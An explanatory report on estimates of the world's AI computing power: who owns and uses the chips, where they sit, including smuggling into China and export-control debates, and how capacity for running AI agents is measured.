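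In tables that list both owners and users, a row's date may not apply to both. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data center in a row dated September 2024, but Anthropic did not agree to rent the site until 2026.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chips in the sales estimates to buyers. Through 2025, all TPUs go to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon and all of Huawei's chips to China. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't name its customers, and many of its direct buyers are server makers.

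Nvidia does tell investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most of 2025, it put "large cloud service providers" at about 50%, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch splits the revenue within the group like this:

1. Start from analysts' estimates. In early 2025, Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%.
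2. Average these with other estimates and divide by 88%, the data center share of Nvidia's revenue at the time.
3. Adjust the shares until they fit both Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending.
4. Increase the chip counts slightly, because the largest buyers pay less per chip.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
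| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

For example, Epoch raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% because, at 11%, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely, since Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work.

The correction for cheaper chips is small:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

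Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than you would estimate from their spending alone. Nvidia sold about 1.05 million chips in the quarter to October 2025, and Microsoft's 21% comes to about 230,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e.

For two other large owners, Epoch has better evidence than a share of revenue. CoreWeave reports its power capacity every quarter, and from this Epoch estimates that it had 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. Epoch tracks SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites directly and estimates that they hold about 550,000 H100e.

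Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the total, including more than 3 million from its own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia said that the five hyperscalers, including Meta, made up slightly over 50% of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that other customers led the growth. Anthropic has also become a buyer, ordering $21 billion of TPU v7s. Epoch estimates that the gigawatt of TPUs due in 2026 would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. A database that still assigned every TPU to Google would list these chips under the wrong company.

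### How much the leading AI developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably over 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the world's running compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) replaced these rough figures in September with medians and intervals for the same date:

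| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of running compute if chips take one quarter to start running and 51% if they take two quarters, so whether the share is "less than half" depends on the delay.

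The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use their chips for other things. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Gemini, DeepMind's model. DeepMind could therefore have had more compute than OpenAI or much less. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 for frontier AI and the rest for the systems that choose posts and ads.

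Epoch says Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI, although the intervals around its estimates for the two companies overlap. Both can be true if the errors in the estimates are related. For example, an error in converting power to H100e would move both estimates in the same direction.

The totals leave out chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the developers' models, such as those Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's. Epoch thinks counting them would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals by roughly 25% each. With a delay of one quarter, the five developers' share would then be about 43%.

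### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in units of power: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The conversion to H100e depends on which chips used the power. The table uses Epoch's figures for the IT power each chip needs, which excludes cooling:

| Chip | Power per chip | H100e per megawatt | If it used all 1.9 GW |
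|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 W | 679 | 1.3 million H100e |
| B200 | 2,080 W | 1,216 | 2.3 million H100e |
| B300 | 2,258 W | 1,120 | 2.1 million H100e |

OpenAI used a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell chips, so its total must be between 1.3 million and 2.3 million H100e. Epoch estimates that the 0.6 GW from 2024 held 386,000 H100e. If OpenAI kept those chips, the 1.3 GW it added in 2025 must have held about 1.36 million H100e to reach Epoch's total, or about 1,040 per megawatt. This would mean that roughly three-quarters of the new power went to Blackwells and the rest to Hoppers, which is plausible for 2025.

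The largest remaining question is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers whole facilities or only computing equipment. If it covers whole facilities, about 30% of it goes to cooling and other losses, and the estimate falls to about 1.2 million H100e, just below the bottom of Epoch's interval. But Epoch also divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices, and got a result broadly similar to its main estimate.

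Anthropic's power figure is less reliable. It comes from an internal OpenAI memo, which put its competitor Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

### How concentrated is AI development?

Five companies own 71% of the compute, while the five leading developers use around 40% of what is running. Owners rent chips to thousands of other businesses and use many for tasks such as recommending videos, so a few companies can own most of the chips without doing nearly all AI development. They can still decide who gets to rent their chips next, which matters when compute is scarce.

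Use is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than the world:

20% × 1.33⁵ ≈ 80% after five years

The two companies couldn't continue at that rate for much longer, because they would run out of chips to take over from other users. Their growth would then depend on how many new chips the industry makes.

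Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for as much as $15 billion a year. The deal shifts use of the chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic but doesn't change who owns them, where they are or the world total. The December 2025 ranking is therefore a poor guide to late 2026.

These figures don't measure how good a developer's models are. They also combine compute used for research with compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025.

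### Where the chips are

In its imports database, launched on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. 何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, reports that the US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. If designers sold about 11 million H100e in those six months, roughly 8.6 million went to the United States.

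The share of compute located in the United States (72%) and the share owned by hyperscalers (71%) are close only by coincidence. Hyperscalers have data centers abroad, and other companies own chips in the United States.

The main evidence is customs records, which list the value of goods crossing a border by product category, but the categories are too broad to identify AI chips directly. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, worldwide imports in the category for processors and controllers totaled $304 billion in 2023, nearly eight times Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products in about the same period.

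Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch starts with shipments from there to estimate which countries the chips go to. It adds production data for chips that never cross a border, such as those that Chinese companies make and use at home.

Adding up all imports would count some chips twice, because many shipments don't go straight to their final destination. Chips can stop in another country for assembly into servers, and Hong Kong, the largest importer in the processor category, re-exports much of what it receives.

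China received about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. This is because Nvidia designed weakened models for China and because Chinese chips have lower performance.

Epoch's sales and smuggling estimates provide a rough check on China's share at the end of 2025:

| Source of chips in China | H100e |
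|---|---|
| Nvidia's legal sales since 2022 | 400,000 |
| Huawei, 2024–2025 | 710,000 |
| Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2024–2025 | 660,000 |
| Total | 1.8 million |

That is 9% of the 20 million H100e sold by then, close to the 10% from customs records. Without the smuggled chips, the share would be 6%.

Lists of known data centers are a worse basis for comparing countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on individual AI clusters, but labeled the Chinese figures lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

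### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the world total. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China, which would put China's share at the end of 2025 between 7% and 14%. The American share would change much less, because most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia.

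Some of the evidence comes from a mismatch in customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At SemiAnalysis's 2023 price of about $270,000 for a server with eight H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 95,000 chips. That is a seventh of Epoch's middle estimate, so most of the estimate rests on other evidence, such as indictments and news reports.

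SemiAnalysis's own figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is the power of the computing equipment, 1.5 GW corresponds to about 1 million H100e if the chips are Hoppers or 1.8 million if they are B200s. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

Epoch AI excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent. Customs records don't show this use either, because the chips never enter the country. US rules generally allowed these rentals in early 2026, but the government has since tightened them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 imply that Chinese companies were renting roughly 300,000 to 400,000 H100e abroad.

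Legal chips can also be hard to assign to a location. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Those chips equal a third of the compute in the table above, but nobody could use them for AI while they were in storage.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They worked from satellite images:

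1. They identified the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives the power available for computing. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the blur of moving fans. Three of the four were, with a capacity of about 170 megawatts.
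3. They used Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay, to estimate which chips filled the racks. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.
4. They converted these to about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its interval.

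Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly 40% as many as B200s and B300s provide. Huawei therefore needs more than twice as much electricity for the same peak computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so chip supply is probably the tighter limit.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes another large site, which may come sooner and would use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so the new site's 160,000 chips would provide close to 80,000 H100e, about the same as Horinger has now.

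Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the compute gap between the United States and China. Colossus 2 is 14 times as powerful as Horinger, but the United States has received only about seven times as much compute as China. China's chips may be spread over more sites.

### What the counts mean for export controls

Supporters of strict controls use these counts to argue that the controls are working and that loosening them would greatly help China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would add three million H100e to the roughly 1.8 million China had at the end of 2025, for a total of about 4.8 million.

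The size of that effect depends on how many chips would arrive. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the US rule of January 2026 could permit up to one million chips, a third as many. Beijing also limits the number, as the stockpile in Hong Kong shows.

The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. This depends heavily on which count of Huawei's chips is right. By Epoch's estimate, Huawei's 2025 chips came to 530,000 H100e, so a hundredfold increase would be 53 million. That is about as much as Nvidia would sell in 2027 if industry sales kept growing 2.5 times a year and Nvidia kept its share of about two-thirds. The claim holds up only with a much lower starting point, such as the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips. Huawei is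 still far behind Nvidia on either count.

Critics object to comparing chips at all. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, sharing memory between them and adapting its software. Huawei's tests give this some support, since the 910C came closer to an H100 than its peak speed suggests. But better systems can't make up for most of the gap. If Chinese data centers got twice as much useful work out of each unit of peak speed as American ones, the United States would still have about 3.5 times as much effective compute.

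The national shares are better evidence that a gap exists than of its cause. China might have bought far more Nvidia chips without export controls, but estimating how many more would require forecasting Chinese demand. A country with a small share can also have enough chips for a particular purpose. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers. Those chips wouldn't bring China close to the American total, but they could matter a lot to a developer that obtained many of them.

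Better enforcement would require information that sales and customs data don't contain. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines ways for regulators to verify where a chip is. Location checks could reveal smuggling, but not who is renting the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends "Know Your Customer" rules, which would give the US government information about how Chinese customers use compute.

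Even if we know who the customer is, we don't necessarily know who benefits. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese developers reach users around the world. An American company can run a Chinese model on American chips in an American data center, and all three databases would count that compute as American.

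## What the total says about capacity to run AI models

The same total in H100 equivalents can represent very different capacities to run AI models. Twenty million H100e could be 20 million H100s, or about 7.9 million B300s in GB300 racks. The B300s would have about ten times the capacity, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how well each chip runs AI agents. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task, such as fixing software, by taking many steps and using tools.

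### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each of the model's weights from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every token and does little arithmetic with each weight, so memory speed is usually the limit.

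For a single user, the limit on decode is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

A model of 70 billion numbers at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and must read the whole model for each token, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second. Reading the model takes 21 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the 0.07 milliseconds the arithmetic for one token would take at peak speed. A B200 or B300 in a rack reads 8,000 gigabytes a second and could generate 114 tokens a second.

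That is 2.4 times the H100's speed, close to the ratio of 2.53 in H100e. The larger differences between chips come from how many users they can serve at once. A chip reads the model only once to write the next token for every user in a group, so larger groups produce more tokens per read.

But for every new token, the chip also reads that user's own KV cache, which stores the results of processing the conversation so far. For the open model Kimi K2.6, which is 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, Epoch AI puts the cache at about 0.28 gigabytes for an 8,500-token conversation. At the same rate, a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.2 gigabytes. If 120 users have conversations that long, the chips have to read about as much cache data as model data.

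The caches also have to fit in memory. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s and B200s, two chips that count equally in H100e. The B300s held about 43 million tokens of context in fast memory, and the B200s held 22 million. A B300 has only about 50% more memory than a B200, but the model takes up the same space on both, so the B300 has roughly twice as much left for caches.

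Large models also need fast links between the chips they run on. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. A GB300 rack has fast links between all 72 of its chips, while an ordinary server has them between only eight.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index is a modeled estimate, not a measurement, of how much agent work each chip could do on the same workload, expressed in GB300 equivalents.

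Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two of the index's main results. A GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, and a B300 in a GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-chip server. Together they give this comparison:

| Chip | H100e | Index, with an H100 as 1 | Index, in GB300 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
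| H100 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 2.27 | about 13 | 0.53 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 2.53 | about 25 | 1 |

These three chips stay in the same order, but the gaps between them grow much wider. The rack's advantage over the eight-chip server rises from 11% to 90%, so an estimator has to know how buyers connect their chips as well as how many they buy.

The index also lowers the older chips' share of capacity. Among Nvidia's main chips sold through October 2025, the H100 and H200 provided about 40% of the 8-bit computing power. If H200s score like H100s and all the B300s are in racks, the two older chips provided 6% to 14% of the capacity to run agents. The range is wide because it allows the B200 to score anywhere between its H100e rating and the GB300's index.

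### Why inference capacity grew faster than computing power

Li estimates that, across all chips sold to date, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from newer chips, which raised the average capacity per H100e by about 77%.

Li expects the pace to slow. A simple illustration shows one reason why. Suppose the world had only H100s and B300s in GB300 racks. For each H100e, the B300s have about ten times the inference capacity, so the average rises as their share grows:

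| B300s' share of 8-bit computing power | Average inference capacity per H100e | Yearly growth in inference capacity if computing power grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 | – |
| 55% | 6.0 | 4.2× |
| 80% | 8.2 | 3.6× |
| 100% | 10.0 | 3.2× |

The first two shares are roughly Blackwell's share of the real stock in mid-2025 and mid-2026, assuming that Nvidia kept supplying two-thirds of new capacity and sold almost only Blackwells. The resulting 4.2-fold growth is close to Li's 4.6. Replacing H100s with Blackwells can raise the average only until Blackwells make up nearly the whole stock. After that, inference capacity grows at the same rate as computing power.

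Inference capacity will again outgrow the H100e total if Rubin's average gain in throughput per megawatt is larger than its gain in 8-bit speed. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput of GB300 racks per megawatt on agent work. That is the most favorable case, so the average gain is probably much smaller.

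### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

In May 2026, Emberson and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, published an estimate for Epoch AI of how many tokens a second the world's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce. They calculated it like this:

1. **Count the racks.** There were 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks at the end of 2025, with roughly 40% of the world's computing power.
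2. **Choose a model and a request.** They assumed that every rack serves Kimi K2.6. A typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.
3. **Find the limit for one GB200 rack.** Arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading the model 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds however many users there are, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The rack can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts:

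   time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × users and 869 + 0.5 × users

A GB200 rack's calculated output stops rising at 869 users, when it produces 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 667,000 a second. Emberson and Sevilla fitted their calculation to 111 runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, in which the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. They then multiplied this by the number of racks and repeated the calculation for longer prompts.

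The full model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. This makes decode up to about three times faster but doesn't speed up processing the prompt.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
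| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

The range from 0.5 billion to 20 billion overstates the effect of long prompts. Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the total number of tokens processed, which is in the last column and calculated from the other two, falls less than threefold. Most of the drop in output occurs because the racks process 16 times as much input for each token they generate.

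### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Emberson and Sevilla concluded that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. They estimated that supply grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. For demand, they cited Google's traffic and a worldwide estimate from the technology newsletter Exponential View, both of which grew about tenfold in a year.

But traffic was still low relative to capacity. Exponential View's figure works out to about 5 billion tokens a second, probably including input. That is 3% to 8% of what the Blackwell racks could process, based on the totals in the last column above. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would take more than two years to catch up. It would catch up about eight months sooner if half the racks were reserved for training and research.

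The case for an earlier shortage depends on how much AI software engineers might use. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks could produce 6 billion with medium prompts but only 500 million with the longest ones. The 4 billion figure is a weak guide to actual demand because it is based on a reported spending limit of $300 a day for some Apple engineers, and most engineers probably use less.

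The estimate for long prompts also assumes that every request is new. An agent's input at each step usually repeats almost everything from the previous step, so the system can reuse the cache. In Quilici and colleagues' recorded coding sessions, more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. The 500 million figure is therefore probably too low for agents, provided the system has enough memory to keep the caches.

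Smaller models are a more serious problem for the forecast. Assuming a fixed model size is useful for calculating supply, but users want a task done and will switch to a smaller model that can do it. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold each year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science exam at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

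If those price cuts came entirely from efficiency, the capacity to do a fixed set of tasks would be growing faster than tenfold a year. But some of the cuts may have come from lower profit margins or from companies selling at a loss.

Efficiency can also increase demand, because cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's result is more relevant to forecasting chip demand than Roodman and Bye's, because it describes what buyers pay as they move to newer models rather than the cost of repeating what AI could already do.

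Chips were scarce in 2026 even though recorded traffic was far below the racks' theoretical capacity. The estimate assumes every rack is running, serves customers all day and uses a model smaller than the leading ones. Epoch thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, for example. But the estimate also leaves out more than half the world's computing power. It is good evidence that long prompts use up capacity quickly, but weak evidence about when a worldwide shortage would begin.

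### What measured benchmarks find

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that runs AI models on real chips. Its AgentX test replays recorded coding sessions, keeping their lengths, pauses and branching but replacing the text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, and anyone can inspect the settings and logs. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, a much higher ratio of input to output than in any of Epoch's three cases.

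AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis, is the closest measured check on the index's figure of 25. It counts how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports 57.5 agents per chip on a GB300 rack and 1.4 on an H200, a ratio of 41. The article's headline ratio is 20, possibly because the benchmark's main measure is agents per megawatt and a GB300 uses more power. The index's figure falls between these two ratios.

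InferenceX results also support a large advantage, but its size depends heavily on the model. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 had 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5. On MiniMax M3, eight-chip servers delivered more performance per dollar than racks, partly because the racks cost more and their software was less tuned. On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar within a narrow range of response times, when the two ran different software. An index that gives each chip a single value can't capture these reversals.

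Software can change this capacity without new hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimized code tripled the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200s. In a test by WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, adding shared storage for old context gave an eight-chip B300 server 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. Both results come from companies promoting their own products, but gains of this size would equal more than a year's growth in the world's 8-bit computing power.

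Results also depend on how quickly each user needs an answer. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system in the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark produced 48,929 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once. Each user got 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second. A throughput figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of users and the speed each one got.

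### Choosing between the measures

| Purpose | Best measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing countries', owners' or designers' total computing power | H100 equivalents |
| Estimating computing power for training | H100 equivalents, with the number format stated |
| Tracking the world's capacity to run agents | Inference Performance Index |
| Comparing two large stocks of different chips for agent work | Inference Performance Index |
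| Choosing chips for a known model and speed | Measured benchmark |
| Planning a site with limited electricity | Measured agents or tokens per megawatt |

H100e suits training better than inference because training processes many tokens at once, as prefill does. It is also the easiest measure to apply because it needs only a chip count and a peak rate. Converting an existing H100e total into the index requires knowing the number of each chip and the systems they are in.

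Measured results can't replace either one for a world total. InferenceX's list of tested chips omits Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lacks results for many combinations of chip and model. Researchers in Edinburgh and London are building a benchmark that includes newer chip designs, but EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) emphasizes that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

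Inference capacity is harder to estimate for chips with unusual memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips have no high-bandwidth memory. They keep data on the processor itself and can move it at 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200. A count of high-bandwidth memory would leave them out, and H100e would not reflect their memory speed. As Nvidia sells more of its Groq-based chips, estimators will need measured results for them before adding them to an inference total.
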